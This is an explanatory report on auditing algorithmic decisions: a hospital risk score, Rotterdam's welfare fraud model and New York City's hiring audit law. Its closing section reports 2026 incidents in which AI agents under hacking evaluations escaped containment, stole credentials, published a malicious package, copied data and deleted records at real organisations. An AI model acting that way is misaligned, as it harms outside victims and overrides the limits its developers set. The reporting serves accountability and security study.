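The amendments also restrict special purpose credit programmes, and in June the CFPB withdrew its guidance on setting them up, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026). That makes it harder to use the alternative Upstart had proposed. The CFPB has also narrowed a rule, not yet in force, that would make lenders collect data on small-business loans much as they do for mortgages. Lenders that the narrower rule leaves out won't have to ask borrowers their race, so anyone checking those lenders for discrimination will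 still have to infer borrowers' race from surnames and addresses.

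## A hospital risk score and a welfare fraud score opened by outsiders

Upstart's model predicted repayment, which is what a lender wants to know. Other organisations want to know something that nobody records directly, such as how much care a patient needs, so their developers train a model to predict a proxy. If the proxy is bad, the model can predict it accurately and still harm people. Researchers found this in a US hospital algorithm in 2019. Journalists later analysed a welfare fraud model from Rotterdam that was trained on past fraud investigations, which were also an unreliable guide to who was breaking the rules.

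### Predicting cost to find need

Many American hospitals run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to help choose who gets them. By industry estimates from 2019, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the largest. It was Impact Pro, made by a division of UnitedHealth Group, according to GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. At the hospital they studied, it worked like this:

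1. The software read a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs. It did not use race.
2. It predicted the patient's total medical costs for the coming year and turned the prediction into a risk score.
3. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

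A patient who fell just short received no refusal, because she had not applied for anything. She might never have heard of the programme.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They checked whether Black and white patients with the same score went on to have the same outcomes. For a score R and an outcome Y, the test is

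average Y of Black patients with score R = average Y of white patients with score R

Black and white patients with the same risk score had roughly the same costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients cost $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

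Both results were possible because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Poorer patients can find it hard to reach a doctor even with insurance, and the researchers also cite distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Suppose hospitals spend $2,000 per condition on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A predicted cost of $8,000 then means four conditions for a white patient and five for a Black one, and predicting cost more accurately would not close that gap.

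Comparing selection rates would also not have revealed that the software selected too few Black patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those the software selected automatically, so it selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients and would easily have passed the adverse impact test that the monitor used at Upstart. But Black patients were much sicker on average, so their share should have been even higher.

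To estimate how much higher, the researchers simulated a correction. They compared the white patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two were equally ill, and the share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but nobody retrained a model to get the 46.5%. The simulation relied on illnesses recorded in the year the score was meant to predict, which software choosing patients in advance would not have. When the researchers did train new models on different targets, the Black share of the top 3% changed less:

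| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients it selected also accounted for about a quarter less spending, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme to save money. However, these programmes save money mostly by preventing emergencies, so total cost was a doubtful target even for that purpose.

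Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

### How the researchers got the data

The researchers did not need the manufacturer's permission because the hospital, as a customer, held the scores, the insurance claims and the medical records, and the researchers could link them. A health care foundation funded the work. The researchers signed no confidentiality agreement and did not contact the manufacturer until they had finished. In most of the earlier cases, analysing the pooled records would have embarrassed the organisation that held them. Here the hospital could open its records, and much of the embarrassment fell on the manufacturer.

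The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers began working with the company, without pay, on better targets to predict.

UnitedHealth said publicly that the study had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but hospitals were using it to find the patients who most needed care. The company also called the score "just one of many data elements", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, but doctors' decisions did not change the outcome enough to make this a strong defence. In October 2019 New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that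 the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it.

### Hospital prediction tools since then

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. About 87% of those used it to identify high-risk outpatients, up from 78% a year earlier. About 57% said they had checked all or most of their models for bias, and another 17% said they had checked a few.

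These are hospitals' own answers, and they don't show what each model predicts or what the hospital compared the predictions with. A hospital that compared predicted costs with actual costs in 2019 would have found almost nothing wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes the same point, that cost would have passed conventional validity checks as a reliable, well-measured quantity.

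Averages can hide errors even when the auditor measures the right outcome. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the commercial scores in synthetic patient data released by Obermeyer's team into predicted numbers of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35, close to the actual average of 1.36, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The score underestimated illness by 0.78 conditions in the sickest third of the records and overestimated it in the rest. About half of Black patients' records fell in the underestimated group, compared with a third of white patients'. Even within that group, the score underestimated Black patients' illness more.

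Modenesi and colleagues could do this only because the data recorded illness as well as cost. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a quicker method that needed just 1,024 patients to pick out the least biased target, but it also requires someone to have recorded a better target than cost.

Doctors are badly placed to notice such failures because they see one patient at a time. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the example of a sepsis warning system that hundreds of US hospitals had installed before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

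### Rotterdam's fraud score

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients and investigates some of them each year. From 2017 to 2021, it used a model that the consultancy Accenture had helped build to choose many of the people it investigated. The city might ask a recipient for bank statements or send investigators to her home, where they reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small mistakes could cost people some or all of their benefits. Recipients knew they were being investigated, but government-backed auditors found in 2021 that they could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to a WIRED story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

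Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe the model in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. It used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. About 20 concerned language. The city trained the model on data about people it had already investigated, labelled by whether investigators had found fraud. The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each of which assigned a person a number based on up to nine questions, such as whether the person was female. The model combined the 500 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The city treated the top 10% of scores as high risk and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people in a typical year.

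Lighthouse Reports (2023), a non-profit newsroom, spent nearly two years getting hold of the model and made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. Rotterdam first released the source code, the list of inputs and its own performance tests, and eventually the model itself. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input instead. The journalists found the real records, without names, in the code behind the charts. The city said this should not have happened. Feathers (2023) observes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities disclose much less.

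### Changing one thing about everybody

The journalists first compared the scores of real people, such as parents and non-parents. This showed who scored high but not why, since parents also differ from other recipients in age and relationships. They then made copies of the data that differed in only one characteristic. For example, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other, so any difference between the two sets of scores had to come from gender.

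Parents were almost 1.7 times as common among high scorers as in the data as a whole. When the journalists changed only parenthood, giving everyone one child made people just 1.09 times as common among high scorers, so most of the difference came from other characteristics. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only gender from male to female raised the average score by almost 0.02, because women had other characteristics that lowered their scores. With everything else equal, the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag a woman as a man.

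Language had a larger effect. When the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor, the model was 2.22 times as likely to flag people as when they set it to good. They also tested combinations of traits, and the model flagged the profile of a migrant mother more than five times as often as that of a single Dutch man.

### What the journalists could not tell

The experiments show how a characteristic affected the model's score, but not whether that effect was justified, since some groups may break the rules more often than others. The journalists needed the labels to check this, but Rotterdam withheld them on privacy grounds.

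Even the labels could have misled them, because the city had found its past cases through a mix of random checks, anonymous tips and investigations of particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Suppose men and women break the rules equally often, but investigators find a violation in 60% of cases that start with a tip and 30% of other cases. If two-thirds of the women's cases and one-third of the men's started with a tip, the recorded rate would be 50% for women and 40% for men. A model trained on this data would score women as riskier. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes a similar problem in crime data, where police make more arrests in poorer neighbourhoods.

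The data were unrepresentative in other ways. About half of the people in them had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Age affected the score more than anything else, but only 52 people in the data were under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample of the same size. Changing one characteristic also created some implausible people, such as pensioners with small children. The journalists repeated their tests on synthetic data and mostly got similar results. But they had only the last version of a model that Rotterdam retrained every year.

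In the city's own tests, the model performed 50% better than random selection. If this means that it found violations 1.5 times as often, about 32 of every 100 people it picked would have broken a rule, compared with 21 of 100 picked at random. The other 68 would have been investigated despite breaking no rule. One expert who reviewed the results for the journalists called the model "essentially random guessing", which seems a little harsh.

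### The city's account

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It said that after changing the inputs four times, it stopped using the model in 2021 because it could not remove the bias. It also agreed that Dutch language skills were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. The city defended the aim of finding unreported changes in people's circumstances early, arguing that a long delay makes the outcome worse for the recipient. This is a fair point, since someone overpaid for two years may have to repay much more than someone overpaid for two months.

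Rotterdam's code included a test for whether the model flagged particular groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had never run the test. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, write that Rotterdam discontinued the model in 2023 after the journalists' report. Braun and colleagues date the suspension to mid-2021, before they had the model, so their work can't have caused it. In 2023 the city was designing a replacement and declined to share the details.

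Van Schie and colleagues argue that anyone could have spotted the biases beforehand by examining the model's categories. A list of inputs would have raised questions about language, but it would not have shown how much each input affected the score. For example, whether a person was single had little effect, while the length of the relationship had more.

### What outputs alone would have shown

The two cases show what an auditor gains from each kind of access:

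| What the auditor has | Hospital score | Rotterdam model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and each person's group | The software selects Black patients more often, so nothing looks wrong | The model flags parents and women more often |
| The ability to score invented people | Changing race has no effect, because race is not an input | Gender and poor Dutch raise the score by themselves |
| Documents and code | The model predicts cost | The city never ran its own bias test, and the model is not very accurate |
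| Outcomes | Black patients are sicker than white patients with the same score | Withheld |

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define "black-box" access as the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. "White-box" access adds the model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access adds its data, documents and code. They argue that black-box tests can prove that a fault exists but cannot rule one out, because there are too many possible inputs to try. Even if each of Rotterdam's 315 inputs had only two possible values, there would be about 7 × 10⁹⁴ different profiles. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the answers without fixing the fault, as Volkswagen did with its engines in emissions tests.

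*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit and argues that it has advantages: an auditor can query a model repeatedly, the results reflect how that specific system behaves, and the developer risks less than it would by granting deeper access. The Rotterdam experiments support this, because once the journalists had realistic profiles, they only needed to run the model. The code still helped them find more than 130 rules about which inputs go together, which they used to avoid impossible profiles, such as a childless person with three children.

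Both teams gained most from documents and records, which Casper and colleagues would call outside-the-box access, and neither needed to study the model's inner workings in detail. White-box methods matter more for large language models, where an auditor may be looking for a dangerous ability that ordinary questions don't bring out.

Such access is hard to get. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 35 people who audit AI systems and a catalogue of 390 auditing tools. The auditors struggled to obtain good data, and while many of the tools evaluate a model, far fewer help to discover a harm. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against algorithms, in which discovery is also the first stage. Organisations had abandoned 24 of those algorithms. Unlike the hospital patients, disabled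 people in Arkansas had a loss they could notice, and they noticed at once when an algorithm cut their hours of home care. Nobody in the state could explain the cuts, and it still took three years to get rid of the algorithm.

### Trade secrets, privacy and gaming

Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. When Google lobbied the EU over the AI Act in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to verify a system than "direct access to source code". Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was partly right, since auditors could not have learned who was ill from the hospital software's code alone, but that is a reason to give them records as well as code. Auditors can run tests remotely without copying a model, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors work on site. Financial auditors already sign confidentiality agreements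 and follow rules on conflicts of interest. A leak would still be possible under these arrangements, but a company's own employees pose a similar risk.

Privacy is a stronger objection, because the records belong to the people an audit is meant to protect. Rotterdam's accidental release shows how easily a disclosure that looks careful can go wrong. Still, an approved auditor could have compared scores with outcomes inside the city's systems and published only the totals. Obermeyer's team kept the real medical records private and released synthetic ones for others to study.

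People might also game a fraud model if they know how it works. A recipient could change what she tells a caseworker, though not her age. This is a reason not to publish a model while a city is using it, but it hardly applies to a confidential audit. Rotterdam gave the journalists a model it had stopped using more than a year earlier. By then nobody could game it, but the people it had wrongly flagged had already been investigated.

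## Hiring software and New York City's audit law

Lighthouse Reports needed nearly two years to obtain Rotterdam's model. New York City has tried to spare outsiders a similar effort to examine hiring software. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to have certain tools tested for bias every year and to publish the results. No other government had required such audits of commercial algorithms.

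### What the applicant sees

A woman applies for a job by uploading her CV to a company's website. Software may score the CV, tag it with skills or rank it against the others, and a recruiter may open only the ones near the top. She gets a short refusal or hears nothing. Employers generally don't have to give her a statement of reasons, as a lender would if it refused her credit. If ten companies use the same vendor's tool, she could receive ten refusals that look like separate judgements but largely reflect one score.

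### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that produces a score, ranking, category or recommendation and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the rules that implement the law, software meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

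An employer that uses a covered tool must do the following:

1. It must have an independent auditor test the tool no more than a year before using it. The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But either of them can choose and pay the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.
2. It must publish a summary on the jobs section of its website, with the number of applicants in each group, the results and the source of the data.
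3. It must tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses. A notice on the jobs page is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The law sets no minimum audit result, so an employer can publish very poor results and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

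### Working out an impact ratio

The audit's main result is the impact ratio. It works like the adverse impact ratio in the Upstart case, but it always divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group.

In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). White applicants have the highest rate, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.436 / 0.517 = 0.84. That is above the 0.80 threshold in the "four-fifths rule", below which US agencies generally suspect discrimination. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

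An impact ratio can look fine when the hiring is not, as in these invented cases:

| What happens | Published ratio | What the ratio misses |
|---|---|---|
| A tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The employer interviews the top ten, who are all men. | 1.00 for women | No woman gets an interview |
| 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men could do the job. The tool selects 40 of each. | 1.00 for women | At least 20 capable women lose out, and possibly no capable men |
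| Ten employers pool their data, each with 100 applicants from groups A and B. Nine select 50 from each group. The tenth selects 50 from A and 20 from B. | 0.94 for group B | The tenth employer's own ratio is 0.40 |

Pooling is legal as long as an employer that has already used the tool contributes its own data. Impact ratios are unstable for small groups. In the city's example, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The rules therefore let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically sensible, but the summary may then give only the number of applicants and the selection rate for the smallest groups, without an impact ratio. The law also doesn't require tests for age or disability.

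Many applicants decline to state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out too. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected them, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them. Suppose the tool selected 40 of a group's 100 known applicants and 50 applicants are unknown. The group's selection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%. If the most selected group's rate is 50%, the published ratio would be 0.80, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20.

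Calculated this way, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.80, though Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

The first large check on compliance took place in autumn 2023, when Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices as a job seeker would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

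The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants. The audits they found were in page footers, lists of frequently asked questions and downloadable files, and none explained its results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

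It is tempting to conclude that only 5% of employers obeyed the law, but the figures don't show that. If all 267 employers used covered tools, 5% of them published an audit. If only those 14 did, every one of them complied. Wright and colleagues list several possible reasons for finding nothing:

- The employer has no such tool, or has decided that the law doesn't cover the one it has.
- It has never heard of the law, or is still looking for an auditor.
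- It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it.
- It published everything where the students didn't look, or sends its notices by email or post.

Some of these are violations and some are legal, but nobody outside the company can tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The law's definition of a covered tool causes much of the trouble. Suppose one employer bases 40% of its decision on a software score, 30% on experience and 30% on a written test. The score has the most weight, so the employer needs an audit. A second employer uses the same software but gives the score 30% and the other two 35% each, so it needs none. An applicant could get the same score from both and be entitled to notice from only one. The employer decides how to describe its process, and the law gives nobody a formal way to challenge that description. When the researchers emailed the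 employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

Limiting the law to tools that influence decisions makes sense, since a city gains little from auditing a spreadsheet. But as Wright and colleagues recommend, the limit could depend on what the software produces, which outsiders can at least find out from the vendor, instead of on how much weight a manager gives it.

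### Which audits get published

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.80, but employers do not publish every audit. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.80. Some of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.80 for two groups.

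Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains why a company's lawyers might advise against publishing audit results. A rejected applicant could use a published ratio of 0.70 as evidence in a discrimination suit, which can cost the company far more than the city's fines. The law therefore gives employers with the worst results the strongest reason to withhold them.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.80. This conflicts less with the earlier figures than it seems to, because a full audit has 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and 14 combinations. If each ratio had the 2.3% chance of being low that the earlier figures imply, independently of the others, about 41% of audits would contain at least one low ratio.

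They also found audits that gave readers no information about real applicants. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few records of its own, and some auditors had used scores from a random number generator. A test on random scores will rarely show bias, even if the tool is biased. Employers can also leave out particular time periods if they disclose the omission. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

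### Who could have complained

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, mostly waits for complaints. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published. An applicant who receives no notice has no reason to suspect that the employer used a tool, and even if she does, she can't tell whether the law covers it. She also can't sue over a missing audit or notice, though she can still sue for discrimination. Auditors know which of their clients withheld a report, but the law doesn't require them to tell anyone, and they would probably lose business if they did.

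The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits local government, examined the DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff posed as complainants and rang 311, the city's public helpline. In 75% of the calls, the complaint never reached the DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI, sells these audits and had produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.)

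The DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and the way companies posted the results. The DCWP had taken the 32 from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so its review left out employers that had published none.

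The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including demonstrations of the tools and better handling of complaints. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violators without them. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that the agency does have that power. If the Comptroller is right, the agency could ask a sample of employers that have posted nothing what software they use and how. Their answers would do more to explain the lack of postings than further website searches would.

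The agency may become more active. It has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who was a senior federal consumer protection official. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them.

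### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about people must tell them so. If a decision significantly affects someone and she believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 lets her ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She can also complain to a national regulator.

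These duties apply more widely than New York's because they don't require the software to outweigh every other factor in a decision. The Act exempts systems that don't materially influence decisions, unless they profile people, as most candidate-ranking software presumably does. A developer that claims the exemption must write down its reasons and show them to regulators on request. However, developers of hiring systems assess their own compliance, and the Act doesn't make employers publish selection rates, so an applicant in Paris could learn why she was turned down without learning how women as a group had fared.

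She will also have to wait, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due in August 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Commission can already enforce the separate rules for developers of general-purpose models.

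### Auditors that companies don't choose

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues criticised New York's plan before it took effect because it didn't settle who would select and vet the auditors. They compared 13 audit schemes in other fields, from organic food to nursing homes. In every scheme where a company picks and pays an outside auditor, the auditor needs accreditation, and all 13 give auditors some access to confidential information. People who investigate AI from outside have more often received legal threats. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertising.

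They propose these changes:

- A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditors, or a central fund would pay them.
- Auditors would have a right to the data and systems they need.
- An oversight board would set standards, discipline bad auditors and decide whether to ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit.
- Organisations would disclose which algorithms they use, and a national system would collect reports of harm to help decide whom to audit.

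The board is modeled on the one Congress created for financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor had approved the company's misleading accounts and had also earned consulting fees from it. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that auditors Congress's board could inspect did better work than those it could not. The Gujarat experiment supports paying auditors centrally, though it tested this together with random assignment and backchecks.

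The reporting system looks less useful for harm that people can't see. Complaints about nursing homes predict what inspectors later find, but residents and their families can see how the home treats them, while rejected applicants can't see how the software treated other people. Raji and colleagues also point to research on 311 helplines suggesting that people in poorer neighbourhoods complain less.

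Cost is a serious objection. A federal bill in 2022 would have added 75 staff to the FTC because the agency lacked the capacity for such work, and a board would need its own experts. Accreditation could also shrink an already small market, since Gerchick and colleagues found only 11 auditors, three of whom had produced more than half of the reports. Pooled audits spread the cost across employers but can hide the employer with the worst results. One affordable compromise would be to audit each vendor's tool thoroughly once and then require every employer to report its own selection rates, which takes little more than a spreadsheet. A city would struggle to require the vendor audits, since most vendors are based elsewhere.

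Industry could also capture the auditors or the board. Auditors tend to become lenient with clients they know well, and the evidence is mixed on whether requiring companies to change auditors regularly helps. A board would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies that make the software. Even so, a single employer would find it harder to influence the board than an auditor it pays.

The EU adopted part of this approach later in 2022, in its Digital Services Act. Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must have an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to their data and premises. An auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year, and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, and the user threshold excludes most companies that sell hiring software.

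## AI agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026

In 2026, AI models broke into the computers of several organisations during tests that those organisations had no part in. Unlike a rejected job applicant, who knows that she applied, at least two of the victims noticed nothing until the developer contacted them.

The models were working as agents, which means they carried out long tasks by running commands and visiting websites without a person approving each step. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that developed them, were testing how well the models could hack. Neither company meant them to reach real targets.

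### What Hugging Face knew

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected an intrusion earlier that week. A system of AI agents had gained access to some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials (passwords and access keys). Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets its users share, but it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It had informed law enforcement.

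Hugging Face had a detailed log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and used AI to reconstruct the sequence in hours. The first commercial models it tried refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. These were Anthropic's models, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers. Even with the log, it did not know whose agents had attacked it or which model they ran on.

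The technical report that OpenAI later published shows how the two companies worked it out:

- On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data.
- On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. Nobody yet connected this with Hugging Face.
- On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Its records also contained the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.
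- On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face therefore had a clue that pointed to OpenAI, and it or the police might eventually have followed that clue. But intruders often route attacks through other people's machines, so a server name alone would not have proved much. OpenAI's internal records showed that its own agents had broken in.

OpenAI concedes that some of the signals it saw before the attack could have triggered an earlier response. In late May an internal team saw agents getting onto the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June another alert led staff to a hacking test, but those on call advised that it need not be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They took the service offline and made some fixes, and the tests resumed on 7 July, two days before the attack began according to Forlini's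 timeline.

According to OpenAI, the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and some internal data. One agent also copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. If that dataset belonged to a customer, the customer would have depended on Hugging Face to discover the copying and report it to them.

### Anthropic searches its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that began on 23 July. By the next day the company had found three incidents, the earliest from April. On Monday 27 July it notified the three organisations and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, and on 30 July it told the public. The harm was different in each case:

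- One company happened to share its name with a fictional target. A model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a fuller assessment on 9 September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Another model published a malicious software package in a public library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen systems ran it, including a scanner at a security company. The model stole that company's credentials and used them to enter its database.
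- A third model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the system was real.

Many countries require a company that loses personal data to tell the people affected, but the company can't do so until it knows about the loss. The users in the first company's database therefore depended on Anthropic to search its own records and tell the company, and then on the company to tell them.

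Press accounts disagree about how many victims had noticed the break-ins. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported that none of the three organisations had detected the attacks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic says its AI accidentally hacked three companies during safety tests* reported that two had not, which matches Anthropic's statement. Anthropic had reached only two of the organisations by 30 July, so it could not yet know whether the third had noticed the break-in. In September it said it had notified "all affected parties", so the third had heard within about six weeks of the others, though it may have already known. It is unclear whether "all affected parties" includes the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the malicious package.

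The September assessment disclosed a fourth incident. In August Anthropic was gathering transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, when it found test runs with internet access that its first search had missed. In one of them, from January, an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as serious.

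### When each victim found out

The table compares the known break-ins. Anthropic sent notices to all three of its July victims on 27 July but had reached only two of them by 30 July. It did not say which two, so the table gives both possible dates for each victim.

| Who was harmed | What the agents did | When | Who is known to have noticed first | When the victim learned whose agents they were |
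|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Took credentials, internal data and private code | 9–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July |
| Company with the fictional target's name | Copied user data and deleted records | April or later | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July, or by 9 September |
| Security company | Stole credentials and entered a database | April or later | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July, or by 9 September |
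| Company whose application was exposed online | Broke into the application | April or later | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July, or by 9 September |
| Victims of the January test | Broke into their systems | January | Anthropic, August | By 9 September |

Hugging Face learned who was responsible a week after the attack ended. A company attacked in April would have waited at least twelve weeks to find out, and the victims of the January test at least six months. Hugging Face has a security team with its own AI detection system, and the attack on it was easy to notice because it involved about 17,600 actions in two and a half days. Each of the other break-ins involved a single agent, and an ordinary company is less equipped than Hugging Face to detect one.

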